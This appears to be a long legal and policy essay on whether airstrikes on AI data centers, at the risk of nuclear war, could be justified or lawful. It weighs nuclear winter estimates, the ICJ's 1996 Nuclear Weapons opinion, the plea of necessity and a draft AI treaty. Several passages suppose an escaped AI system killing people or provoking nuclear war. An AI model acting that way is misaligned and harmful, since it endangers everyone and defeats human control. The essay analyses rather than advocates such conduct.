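The estimate of 5 billion deaths comes from a 2022 study that modeled the world's food supply after a nuclear war. In its largest scenario, 4,400 warheads explode over cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and Western Europe. The blasts kill 360 million people. The burning cities then send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, where it blocks sunlight for years. By the end of the second year, more than 5 billion people have no food. Three to four years after the war, calories from the world's main crops have fallen by about 90%.

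The researchers used 2010 population figures, which covered 6.7 billion people. If the same share starved today, about 6.4 billion people would die, and the break-even point would fall from 1.6*d* to 1.25*d*.

Other assumptions in the model may make the estimate too high. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, an overview written for a United Nations panel, notes that the model assumes that food trade stops completely and that people adapt only a little. Other modelers found that if trade continued and countries quickly switched to foods such as seaweed and hardier crops, they could prevent many of the famine deaths, perhaps all. Jehn thinks that nothing in physics or current technology would stop humanity from growing enough food. But it is doubtful whether governments would cooperate after a nuclear war, given that countries restricted rice exports during the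 much milder food crisis of 2007–2008.

Scientists also disagree about the soot. Jehn reports that estimates of how much of a modern city would burn range so widely that some imply nuclear winter is impossible and others that it is guaranteed. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee's review of the evidence for the US Congress, gives no estimate of deaths and notes that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the harvest. Its scenario for a large war has 2,000 warheads, and the committee considers a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it.

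Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes a split between university scientists, who mostly expect a nuclear war to cause severe cooling, and scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, who mostly don't. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their scientists' judgment. That is a reason to check the laboratories' work carefully, but it doesn't show that it is wrong. Both groups also have to guess at things nobody has measured, such as how rubble burns. The UN panel should report in 2027.

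Without nuclear winter, the war in the 2022 model would kill 360 million people directly, and the break-even point would rise to about 22*d*. A strike that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then break even at a 22% chance of nuclear war. A war with China might involve fewer warheads than one with Russia. For a war of 500 warheads between India and Pakistan, the same researchers estimated that 2.5 billion people would go without food, which gives a break-even point of about 3.2*d*.

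Uncertainty about deaths from nuclear war therefore changes the answer by a factor of up to about 18. Estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of hundreds, so a better climate model would not settle the argument about airstrikes.

### Whether strikes would lower the risk

The weakest input is *d*, the fall in the probability that AI ever causes extinction. Lowering that probability is much harder than stopping one project. If a strike only delays superintelligence, *d* is zero unless people use the extra time to reduce the risk. Suppose the risk is 50% and a strike delays superintelligence by one year, with a one-in-ten chance that governments use the year to agree on a treaty that halves the risk. Then *d* is 2.5 percentage points, and the uncorrected formula allows a 4% chance of nuclear war.

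Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates the odds in the standoff that *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts, in which rivals sabotage any attempt to race to superintelligence. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it powerless, a 60% chance that China would then attack and set American development back by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that such a standoff slows AI by six months or more. These are one researcher's guesses, and they don't measure how much safer the delay would make anyone.

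Bombing data centers might also fail to stop a determined builder. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, notes that owners can rebuild data centers, move training elsewhere, spread it across many sites or put it underground. For now, most computing power is concentrated in large buildings, and Delaney thinks that moving or hardening it would take enough time and money for a rival to catch up. The first strikes would therefore probably work better than later ones, since every government would learn from them to hide and disperse its chips. Someone who helped write *Superintelligence Strategy* replied under the article that thousands of AI systems doing automated research would be a visible red line, and that the process would take months. But a government can increase its use of automated research so gradually that no single step looks like the start.

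Methods that would delay AI for longer also tend to be more dangerous. Delaney's list ranges from cyberattacks, covert sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes to nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and electronics over a wide area. Such an explosion might set AI back by years, but it would be a nuclear attack on an entire country. A conventional strike on one building is less likely to start a nuclear war, but also less likely to delay AI much.

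The risk also accumulates if strikes recur. If each strike on a nuclear power carries a 2% chance of nuclear war, ten strikes carry about 18%, and one a year for the thirty years Yudkowsky thought safety research might need would carry about 45%. Advocates reply that a few strikes, or just a credible threat, would persuade others not to build. If so, the total risk could be quite low. But if other governments don't believe the threat, they will build the data center anyway, and striking it could start a nuclear war. Wildeford and Delaney think governments might well dismiss such threats as bluffs.

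A strike based on false intelligence does nothing to prevent extinction but carries the full risk of war. If only one target in five is dangerous, the average *d* falls by four-fifths while *q* stays the same. The forum critic who worried that a hostile AI system might exploit such mistakes added that starting a nuclear war would be an obvious move for a system that could survive one.

The policy could also make *d* negative if governments that expected an attack hid their projects and sped up, as that critic predicted. This danger would be smaller if the coalition making the threat had already stopped its own development.

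Together these discounts can greatly reduce the acceptable risk of nuclear war. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and a campaign of strikes would ideally remove a quarter of it, or 5 points. If there is a 50% chance that the intelligence is right and a 50% chance that the work doesn't move elsewhere, the expected reduction is 1.25 points. If the policy also adds one point of risk by worsening the race, *d* is 0.25 and the acceptable risk of nuclear war is 0.4%. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 95% and thinks strikes would ideally halve it, the same discounts reduce the acceptable risk of nuclear war from 76% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold with others. Even someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about extinction can justify strikes only if they also believe the strikes would work.

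Estimating *q* is no easier. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars, so there is little experience to draw on. India and Pakistan bombed each other's territory in 2019 and 2025 without using nuclear weapons, which suggests that a limited strike need not escalate. But neither was trying to destroy something the other considered decisive for its future. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 review of American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would probably be worse.

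### The Gulf data centers

Until 2026, people could only guess at the harm from bombing commercial data centers. On March 1, while Iran was at war with the United States and Israel, drones hit three data centers in the Gulf that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates and one was in Bahrain. According to *Clouds of war* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, this was the first documented deliberate attack on such facilities in a military operation.

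Moffet and Travers report in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that some banks in the Emirates had outages, and that Amazon advised customers to back up critical data and move their operations to other regions. Iran said that the sites supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. Neither Moffet and Travers nor UNIDIR found any public evidence for this claim. On March 5, American and Israeli forces responded by bombing at least two data centers in Tehran.

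The reported harm was modest, but it could easily have been worse. Moffet and Travers list services that may depend on such buildings, including water supply, electricity, transport and hospital records. Dubai, which has 23 data centers, uses AI in many of its public services. A 2021 fire at a data center in Strasbourg took 3.6 million web pages offline. A bomb can't destroy only an army's data, because many customers share the same machines. Moffet and Travers conclude that Iran's attacks were probably war crimes and that strikes on shared data centers are generally unlawful.

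A cluster built only to train AI would have fewer outside customers than Amazon's cloud, so a strike on it might do less harm to bystanders. Delaney suggests that governments could reduce the harm further by building such clusters in remote places, away from important civilian and military infrastructure. But companies now often use the same sites to train models and to serve customers, and an attacker may not know what else depends on a building.

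The Gulf strikes are also weak evidence about *d*. UNIDIR describes data centers as often the size of small cities, hard to hide and extremely expensive to protect against attack, and the drones did get through. But customers can move their work when a data center fails, as Amazon advised. Training a very large model is harder to move than a bank's website because it needs thousands of chips working closely together, but a company with several large clusters could still do it.

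They give even less evidence about nuclear escalation, since Iran had no nuclear weapons and all three governments were already at war. But one side's attack on data centers led to an attack on the other side's in only four days, which should worry advocates of a strike on a single building. UNIDIR also warns that cloud computing can draw in neutral countries, because an army's data may be stored abroad. In law, damage to neutral countries counts against the proportionality of a defensive campaign, and a coalition that attacked one company's computing facilities around the world would cause a lot of it.

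### Counting future generations

So far the calculation includes only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the evidence, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was much greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild and humanity could last for a very long time. He expected most people to think the opposite.

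If extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, the break-even point rises from 1.6*d* to 21.6*d*. If it would prevent a trillion, the break-even point rises to about 200*d*, and a strike that cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point would be worth carrying out even if it were certain to cause nuclear war. Some philosophers reject this way of counting, arguing that nobody is worse off for never having existed, so the loss of possible people can't outweigh the deaths of real ones. Others accept that future lives matter but give them less weight, and evidence about AI can't settle the disagreement.

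In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that it had to take account of the weapons' capacity to harm "generations to come", for instance through radiation. That concern for people who will be born and suffer counts against nuclear war. The Court did not discuss how to value people who would never be born.

Even people who care about the distant future often object to giving it this much weight. Suppose the extinction risk is 1%, one project accounts for a twentieth of it, and a strike has a one-in-ten chance of making a lasting difference. Then *d* is 1 in 20,000. If only living people count, the strike is justified only if its chance of causing nuclear war is below 0.008%. If a trillion future lives also count, that limit rises to about 1%. At that limit, a government would be accepting an expected loss of 50 million living people for a very small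 chance of saving a future nobody can describe. The same reasoning would make a target of almost any project that someone could connect to extinction, however loosely.

Yudkowsky himself named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, the expected loss seems to require paying. Most people think this reasoning goes wrong somewhere, but it is hard to say where. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that anyone who rejects the conclusion that one should pay must either sometimes give up enormous gains to avoid tiny increases in risk, or accept that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

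The objection has little force against Yudkowsky's own case. If the risk of extinction is 95%, saving people alive today is enough to justify large sacrifices, provided strikes work. A 1% risk isn't too small to act on either, since people buy insurance against smaller ones. The objection applies to arguments that multiply a modest risk by a small chance that bombing helps, then rely on the number of future lives to justify the strikes.

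Counting the future doesn't always favor bombing either, because nuclear war might also destroy it. Survivors might never rebuild, or might build a more violent world that handled dangerous technology worse. They would still know that superintelligence was possible. Suppose that a full nuclear war had a one-in-fifty chance of ending humanity's prospects for good. For someone who thinks the long future outweighs everything else, the break-even chance of nuclear war would then be 50*d*, and counting more future lives would not raise it. A strike that cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would justify at most a 5% chance of nuclear war. If the chance of permanent ruin were one in five, the limit would be 0.5%.

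## State survival in the Nuclear Weapons opinion and the survival of humanity

Some advocates might skip these calculations and argue that the law already makes an exception for survival. Their best evidence is one sentence in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the advisory opinion in which the International Court of Justice declined to say whether a state facing destruction may use a nuclear weapon.

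### What the Court decided

In December 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the Court whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The United States, Britain, France and several of their allies urged the judges not to answer, partly because they considered the question too vague, but the judges voted 13 to 1 to answer it.

The judges looked first for a rule specific to nuclear weapons. All fourteen agreed that no treaty or custom specifically authorizes the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and eleven found no general ban either. Existing treaties limited who could have the weapons and where states could deploy or test them. The General Assembly had passed resolutions since 1961 declaring their use illegal, but too many states had voted against them or abstained for the Court to treat them as law. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon since 1945,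 and governments disagreed about whether states were obeying a rule or whether, fortunately, no occasion had arisen.

The judges then considered the rules that apply to every weapon. A state needs a right to use force under the UN Charter and must also obey the *jus in bello*, which bans weapons that can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. The Court called the fundamental rules of this law "intransgressible" and found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with them. But Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon used against warships on the high seas, or troops in a sparsely populated area, might kill few civilians. The Court noted that nobody had said exactly when such an attack would be legal, or whether it would tend to escalate. It still felt unable to conclude that every possible use would be illegal.

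The Court then said that it could not lose sight of "the fundamental right of every State to survival", and thus of the right to self-defense when survival is at stake, or ignore that many states had relied on nuclear deterrence for decades. It concluded in paragraph 105(2)(E) that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But it could not "conclude definitively" whether their threat or use would be lawful or unlawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", when "the very survival of a State would be at stake". The judges split seven to seven on this paragraph, and the president's casting vote decided the matter.

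### How the judges read the passage

According to *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court*, a commentary on the case, all fourteen judges wrote separate statements. The seven-to-seven vote gives a misleading impression of their views, because some of the seven who voted against the paragraph thought nuclear weapons were always unlawful, while others thought they were sometimes lawful.

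Mohammed Bedjaoui, the Court's Algerian president, who broke the tie, denied in the *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (1996) that the Court was "leaving the door ajar" to legality. It had found nuclear weapons neither legal nor illegal, he wrote, and states should not take that as permission to do as they pleased. He wanted to head off an argument from the 1927 *Lotus* case, in which an earlier international court let Turkey prosecute a French ship's officer because no rule forbade it. He thought the principle behind that decision, that states may do whatever the law doesn't forbid, belonged to its time. He also argued that a state's right to survival doesn't free it from the intransgressible rules, even in extreme danger. Since a state's nuclear weapons might set off a war that endangered everyone, he thought it would be "quite foolhardy" to put its survival above mankind's without hesitation.

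Carl-August Fleischhauer, the German judge on the International Court of Justice, also voted for the paragraph but gave more weight to the survival of the state. In his separate opinion, he argued that a total ban on using nuclear weapons would place the law of war above the right of self-defense, and that for a country under all-out attack, these weapons might be the "last and only alternative" to surrender.

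Rosalyn Higgins of Britain thought the Court had allowed too much. In the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins* (1996) she reasoned that a nuclear strike that met the conditions of self-defense and obeyed the law of war would plainly be lawful, so the Court's doubt had to concern strikes that broke the law of war. The Court had therefore left open the possibility that a state fighting for survival may break that law, which was more than the nuclear powers had asked for. Higgins would have considered survival within the law of war, when weighing unintended civilian deaths against the military advantage. She thought that only a state's survival, or sparing its people vast suffering, could justify the deaths a nuclear weapon would cause, and then only if no other method would work.

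Stephen Schwebel, the Court's American vice-president, called its conclusion "astounding" in the *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Schwebel* (1996). He complained that the Court had found it had no opinion on the gravest question about force. He quoted the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote in 1933 that it is self-contradictory to claim a legal right of self-defense and also deny that the law can judge how a state uses it. Schwebel thought that attacks on cities that killed many millions could not be lawful, but that a nuclear depth charge used against a submarine about to launch nuclear missiles might well be.

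Three dissenting judges at the International Court of Justice thought that no use of nuclear weapons could be lawful. Christopher Weeramantry, in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996), rejected *Kriegsraison*, an old doctrine favored by some German writers that lets a state in extreme danger ignore the laws of war. He objected that the state itself decides when the danger is great enough, and noted that war crimes tribunals had refused to accept the doctrine after 1945. He added that nobody thinks a country attacked with chemical weapons may reply in kind. Abdul Koroma, in the *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996), called the finding on state survival "unsustainable" under existing law. Mohamed Shahabuddeen said the hard question was whether a state could defend itself without endangering "the survival of the human species" and, if not, which should take priority.

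### From one state's survival to everyone's

Supporters of strikes can argue that if the Court would not condemn even a nuclear weapon when one state's survival was at stake, it could hardly condemn a conventional bomb on one data center when everyone's survival was. They don't need to extend the Court's words from states to humanity, since extinction would destroy every state, including the one that launched the strike. Bedjaoui, who cast the deciding vote, was unwilling to rank any state's survival above mankind's, and Higgins wrote that judges must always keep "the physical survival of peoples" in view.

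The comparison of harms is hard to fault, but the legal argument skips a step. The Court was discussing which weapons a state may use once it already has a right of self-defense, and using a less destructive weapon doesn't create that right. The Court tied the right to survival to Article 51, which requires an armed attack. In paragraph 105(2)(C), all fourteen judges agreed that a nuclear threat or attack that breaches the ban on force and fails to meet the conditions of Article 51 is unlawful, with no exception for survival.

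The Court probably did not recognize a right to survival that permits force where Article 51 does not, even if it derived the right of self-defense from a more basic right to survival. Before 1945, governments claimed a broad right of self-preservation, but the Charter replaced it with a narrower rule. The judges are unlikely to have meant to revive the old right in a subordinate clause while agreeing unanimously that Article 51 applies. A separate right to survival would also let any government that feared for its existence attack first. North Korea could invoke it against the United States whenever relations between them got worse.

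The Court never defined a state's survival, either. A state can disappear without anyone dying, as Czechoslovakia did when it split in two at the end of 1992, and a government facing conquest can say its state's survival is at stake even if the conqueror would spare the population. The phrase therefore fits the fear of domination in Case A at least as well as it fits extinction. Even so, the threatened states could lawfully use force only in response to an actual or imminent armed attack.

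The Court did not permit anything either. Lawyers call a finding that the law gives no answer a *non liquet* (Latin for "it is not clear"), and Higgins and Schwebel both criticized the passage for being one. If the *Lotus* principle applied, the Court's silence might amount to a license to use nuclear weapons in extreme cases, but it would not justify airstrikes on AI projects. The Court's doubt in 1996 was whether any rule forbade a particular weapon in all circumstances. Article 2(4) plainly forbids bombing another country, so a state that wants to do so needs an exception.

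The passage matters more in Case C, if an escaped system is killing people on a large scale and lawyers accept that this is an armed attack. The state would then be acting in self-defense, and the question would be how far it could go. It might consider exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to disable the computers the system was using, which would also cut off power to millions of people. If Higgins read the Court correctly, the Court left open whether a state may do this even in breach of the law of war. Weeramantry would have said no, and Bedjaoui's declaration suggests the same answer. Higgins's own approach is more useful than a flat answer because it would require the government to show that saving its population outweighed the deaths it caused and that nothing milder would work.

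### What the Court wrote about the end of civilization

In paragraph 35, the Court wrote that nuclear weapons could "destroy all civilization and the entire ecosystem of the planet". It added in the next paragraph that it had to take this destructive capacity into account to apply the law correctly. People who fear superintelligence can fairly ask for the same treatment, since they believe the technology could do even worse.

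But the Court treated the danger as a reason to restrict force. Several governments own weapons that it thought could end civilization, yet none of its findings allows other states to bomb their missile silos, and it did not hold that possessing the weapons is in itself an unlawful threat. Instead, all fourteen judges found a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. That duty comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it doesn't automatically extend to AI, but it is a better model for a government worried about superintelligence than the passage on survival. Paragraph 35 also counts against bombing a nuclear power, because such a strike might start the war that the Court described.

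The opinion is even less helpful to advocates on threats. The Court said it would be unlawful, for example, to threaten force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". An ultimatum to close an AI industry looks very much like that.

Schwebel did think some drastic threats were lawful. In January 1991 the US Secretary of State, James Baker, warned Iraq of American vengeance if it used chemical or biological weapons, and deliberately let the Iraqis suspect this could mean a nuclear strike. Iraq didn't use them. Its deputy prime minister later said the threat was the reason, though the UN's chief weapons inspector urged caution about that claim. However, Iraq had already invaded Kuwait, and the Security Council had authorized force to expel it, so Baker was warning an aggressor about how its opponents might fight a lawful war, whereas Yudkowsky's coalition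 would be threatening a country that had attacked nobody.

### The state of necessity

If self-defense is unavailable, the closest remaining rule is necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an obligation. The International Law Commission (2001) set out the conditions in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility, and many courts treat them as customary law. Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the act must be "the only way" to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state that suffers the breach, or of "the international community as a whole". A state can't plead necessity if the obligation itself rules that out, or if the state helped cause the emergency.

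One precedent for the plea of necessity is Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*. In March 1967 the tanker, registered in Liberia, ran aground in international waters off Cornwall and began to spill oil. After salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No government protested, and the International Law Commission cites the episode as an example of necessity. The case differs greatly from bombing a data center, because the crew had left the ship and Britain did not attack anyone's territory.

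The plea of necessity can cover more distant dangers than the rule that came out of the *Caroline* affair. In 1997 the International Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's decision to abandon a Danube dam project it had agreed to build with Czechoslovakia. Hungary pleaded ecological necessity. The Court accepted that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but found that Hungary's fears were too uncertain, that it had other ways to deal with them, and that it had helped to bring about the situation.

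If a project now under way were certain to cause extinction, the peril would be imminent in this sense even if extinction were five years off. But extinction with a probability of 5% or 10% is neither certain nor inevitable. The Commission tolerates some uncertainty about the future when the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril, but that would be hard to show while experts disagree so widely.

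The rule about states that helped cause the emergency would count against the countries best able to strike. The United States and China have both encouraged their AI companies, so a court could reasonably find that each had contributed to the danger it cited to justify bombing. A government would have a stronger case if it closed its own projects first, but a court might still hold it partly responsible for starting the race.

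Article 25 refers to the international community as a restriction, so even a state in a genuine emergency may not seriously harm the world's essential interests. The reference also seems to invite states to act for humanity. This reading has some basis, because the Commission explains in its commentary that the essential interest at stake may belong to the international community and not only to the state that acts. Preventing extinction is surely one of the world's essential interests, and so is avoiding nuclear war. A court would therefore have to weigh the two risks against each other, and it would not treat the attacker's own estimates as decisive.

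Even if a state met all these conditions, Article 26 would bar it from using necessity to excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, such as the prohibition of aggression, however great the peril. Governments have abused the plea before. On August 4, 1914, as German troops entered neutral Belgium, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told the German parliament that "necessity knows no law". He admitted that the invasion was illegal and promised to right the wrong afterward.

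Necessity may still excuse uses of force too small to count as aggression. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who drafted an early version of the necessity rule, suggested in 1980 that the peremptory ban might not cover limited operations abroad, such as crossing a border to neutralize a source of trouble that was about to spread. The International Law Commission took no position. If Ago was right, a state might be excused for a small raid on an unattended data center in a country that had lost control of the system inside it. A bombing campaign against a major power would not qualify, especially if it began with attacks on air defenses. Belgium pleaded necessity for NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia before the International Court of Justice in 1999, but the Court dismissed the case in 2004 without considering the argument.

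### Breaking the law and asking for leniency

A weaker version of the survival argument is that the strike is illegal but should be treated leniently. English law took this approach in a famous criminal case. In 1884 two shipwrecked sailors, Tom Dudley and Edwin Stephens, killed and ate a cabin boy to stay alive. The court rejected their defense of necessity and convicted them of murder, but the Crown reduced their death sentences to six months in prison. Thomas Franck, who opposed making states wait for a decisive first strike, used the case in *Recourse to Force* (2002) to suggest that governments might treat some breaches of the Charter similarly, keeping the rule but considering the circumstances when deciding how to respond.

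The International Court of Justice did something similar in 1949. It ruled that Britain had broken the law by sweeping mines in Albanian waters, but it found "extenuating circumstances" because Albania had completely failed to carry out its duties after mines there killed dozens of British sailors. The ruling was the only penalty. A government that had ignored repeated warnings about a reckless AI company (Case B) would be in a position somewhat like Albania's, and other states might forgive whoever destroyed the project. The British operation killed no one, though, and states would be much less forgiving of a strike that killed hundreds of people or started a war.

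A plea for leniency is the most defensible form of the survival argument, since it takes the size of the danger into account without creating a legal right that other governments could abuse. But it can't support the policy that advocates of force want. Leniency comes only after the act, when nobody could check how dangerous the unfinished system would have been. A state can't rely on it in advance, because threatening an illegal strike, as Yudkowsky's plan requires, is itself illegal, even if other states would later forgive the strike. If a coalition planned every strike on the assumption that the world would excuse it, the excuse would in practice become permission. The plea suits a government that has run out of options in a single emergency, admits that it is breaking the law, and is prepared to pay compensation.

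## Whether an AI treaty could authorize force

Governments that want to threaten strikes openly need legal authority before they act, and they might try to create it by treaty. MIRI's November 2025 draft treaty, for example, would ban the development of superintelligence, limit the computing power used to train any model, and permit force under Article XII. Whether that permission would be valid depends on whether the target has joined the treaty, has left it, or never belonged.

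### What the draft permits

Article XII lets any member state take Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The target may be a government or a private group, inside or outside the member states. The actions range from cyber sabotage and chip seizures to military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and used only as a last resort. Except in emergencies, a state must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

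The attacking state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop, though it may delay this until security permits. It may not annex territory or use the strike to change a regime. The other members promise not to retaliate, not to impose sanctions over the strike, and not to treat it as aggression. That promise also binds the member whose data center was destroyed, so a government that joined would give up its right to defend itself against any strike that met the article's conditions.

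A single state decides whether to strike, and an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, reviews the decision afterward. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council acts by unanimous consensus, so it could not find fault with an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker agreed. The version of *Article XII* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also requires the Council to report its review to a conference of all the members, which the November draft does not.

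Under Article XI, which covers disputes, a member accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. But states don't need that recommendation to strike, and the consensus rule means the Council could never recommend a strike on the United States or China. In practice, the two countries most able to build a superintelligence would judge each other. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling, but they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

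The trigger in Article XII is also loose. It covers activities "aimed at" superintelligence that violate other articles, and one of those articles bans training with more than 10²⁴ operations (the elementary calculations that chips perform). Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. A suspicious government could describe a forbidden but fairly ordinary training run as a first step toward superintelligence, and the article gives no clear basis for rejecting that claim.

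### Self-defense or authorization

MIRI's proposed agreement relies on two inconsistent legal theories. Article XII first cites the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, adding that the scale and speed of the danger may require pre-emptive action. MIRI's summary likewise describes the agreement as acknowledging a right that states already have. But the next paragraph of Article XII "authorizes" Protective Actions, as if the treaty created the right. If building a superintelligence gave every state a right of self-defense, the authorization would be unnecessary. If it doesn't, because building one is not an armed attack, then Article 51 provides no legal basis for Protective Actions.

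The members couldn't solve this by agreeing on a broader reading of Article 51 of the UN Charter. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement about what a treaty means carries weight only if it is between the treaty's parties, and the Charter has 193. If Article XII works at all, it therefore has to work as a new authorization of force.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite don't show that an AI treaty could authorize force. The most important is Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which MIRI offers as an example of explicitly legal military action. Chapter VII does allow such action, but it gives the power to the Security Council, not to any group of states that signs a treaty. The Council also imposed the UN sanctions on Iran. Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was reportedly an American and Israeli operation, but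 neither government has offered a legal defense of it. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, both claimed self-defense, and neither relied on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The closest precedent is Operation Desert Fox, in which American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. Iraq had broken disarmament obligations, much as a cheating member of the AI treaty would have. But the Security Council had imposed those obligations, and the two governments said they were enforcing its resolutions. Russia and China objected that only the Council could decide to use force to uphold them. The episode is better evidence that powerful states will attack weapons programs than that a treaty can authorize such attacks.

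### A strike on a state that has joined

The best argument for Article XII is that members would have consented. Force that a government agrees to on its own territory doesn't breach the Charter. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, think that consensual force falls outside the Charter's ban altogether, while some lawyers think it is a breach that consent excuses. On Buchan and Tsagourias's view, a treaty could in principle make a strike on a member lawful from the start.

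Lawyers have examined whether a treaty could authorize force against Niger. On July 26, 2023, the army overthrew the country's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) gave the new rulers a week to reinstate him or face possible military action. Niger was a member and had accepted a 1999 protocol that lets a council of member states order military intervention, by a two-thirds vote, when someone overthrows an elected government.

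Buchan and Tsagourias consider the threat lawful. They argue that a treaty binds a state even after its government changes, and that a state can withdraw by the agreed procedure if it objects. If intervention required new consent when it happened, the clause would be pointless, because a junta would not consent to its own removal. Opinio Juris' *An Option for ECOWAS* (2024) reaches the same conclusion, and adds that a member remains bound for a year after it begins to withdraw.

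Other lawyers disagree. Erika de Wet, whom Buchan and Tsagourias quote, holds that a state must also consent at the time of the intervention, and that customary law lets it withdraw earlier consent whenever it likes. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS Threat to Use Force in Niger* found that an invitation from Niger was the only possible legal basis for an intervention, and noted that the Charter forbids regional organizations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's approval.

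The International Court of Justice has not decided how a state withdraws consent to force that it gave in a treaty. In its 2005 judgment on the war in the Congo, it held that the Congolese government could withdraw, without any formalities, its permission for Ugandan troops to operate on its side of the border. Buchan and Tsagourias infer that a state must use the formal procedure to withdraw consent it gave formally, in a treaty. That is a reasonable inference, but the Court did not have to decide the point because it regarded the permission as older than the agreement the two countries had signed.

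Governments' conduct doesn't settle the matter either. Birath (2024), in *How Africa Shapes International Law*, argues that ECOWAS has established a legal practice of intervening by prior consent or in support of democratic legitimacy, based on its operations in Liberia, Sierra Leone and The Gambia. The first two began before the 1999 protocol existed. Senegal's troops entered The Gambia in 2017 after the president refused to accept his election defeat, and Senegal justified this by citing an invitation made at the time by the winner, Adama Barrow.

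The African Union has a stronger clause that it has never used. Article 4(h) of its Constitutive Act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if its Assembly of heads of state decides to. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council told Burundi to accept peacekeepers or face intervention under this article. Burundi refused, and the following month African leaders decided that the situation did not warrant intervention. De Wet's side sees this as a sign that Burundi's refusal mattered legally. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the leaders may instead have thought the violence was not grave enough, and that very few states had objected to the threat on legal grounds.

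### Cyprus and the danger of letting one state decide

In the African treaties, a collective body decides whether to intervene. Article XII leaves the decision to one state, so it is closer to the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the new republic's independence and its constitution, which divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Article IV, quoted in Kareklas's *International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus*, required the three to consult if anyone broke the treaty. If they couldn't act together, each reserved "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring the arrangements the treaty had created.

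In July 1974 officers from Greece led a coup against the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later and relied on Article IV of the Treaty of Guarantee, saying at first that it had acted to guarantee the island's independence. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkish forces attacked again and took more than a third of the island, where they remain. Turkey never restored the 1960 constitution, and it alone recognizes the separate state that Turkish Cypriot leaders declared in 1983. Lawyers still dispute whether the "action" Article IV permitted included force, and whether the clause was valid if it did.

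The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues is more careful than the Cyprus treaty. Its Article XII explicitly names military action, bans permanent occupation, and ends the operation when the coalition certifies that the threat is over. But the attacker still decides whether there is a threat, and if it sits on the Executive Council, it could probably block the certification. The problem also grows with membership. Cyprus had three guarantors. If a hundred states joined the AI treaty, each would be consenting to attack by any of the other ninety-nine, based on the attacker's own view of the evidence.

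### Peremptory norms and the limits of consent

Article 53 of the Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. In 2006 Giorgio Gaja, who was then drafting rules on international organizations for the International Law Commission, wrote that a state may validly agree to a specific intervention, but that a general consent allowing another state to intervene "on its own initiative" would be inconsistent with the peremptory norm on the use of force. Article XII gives that kind of general consent.

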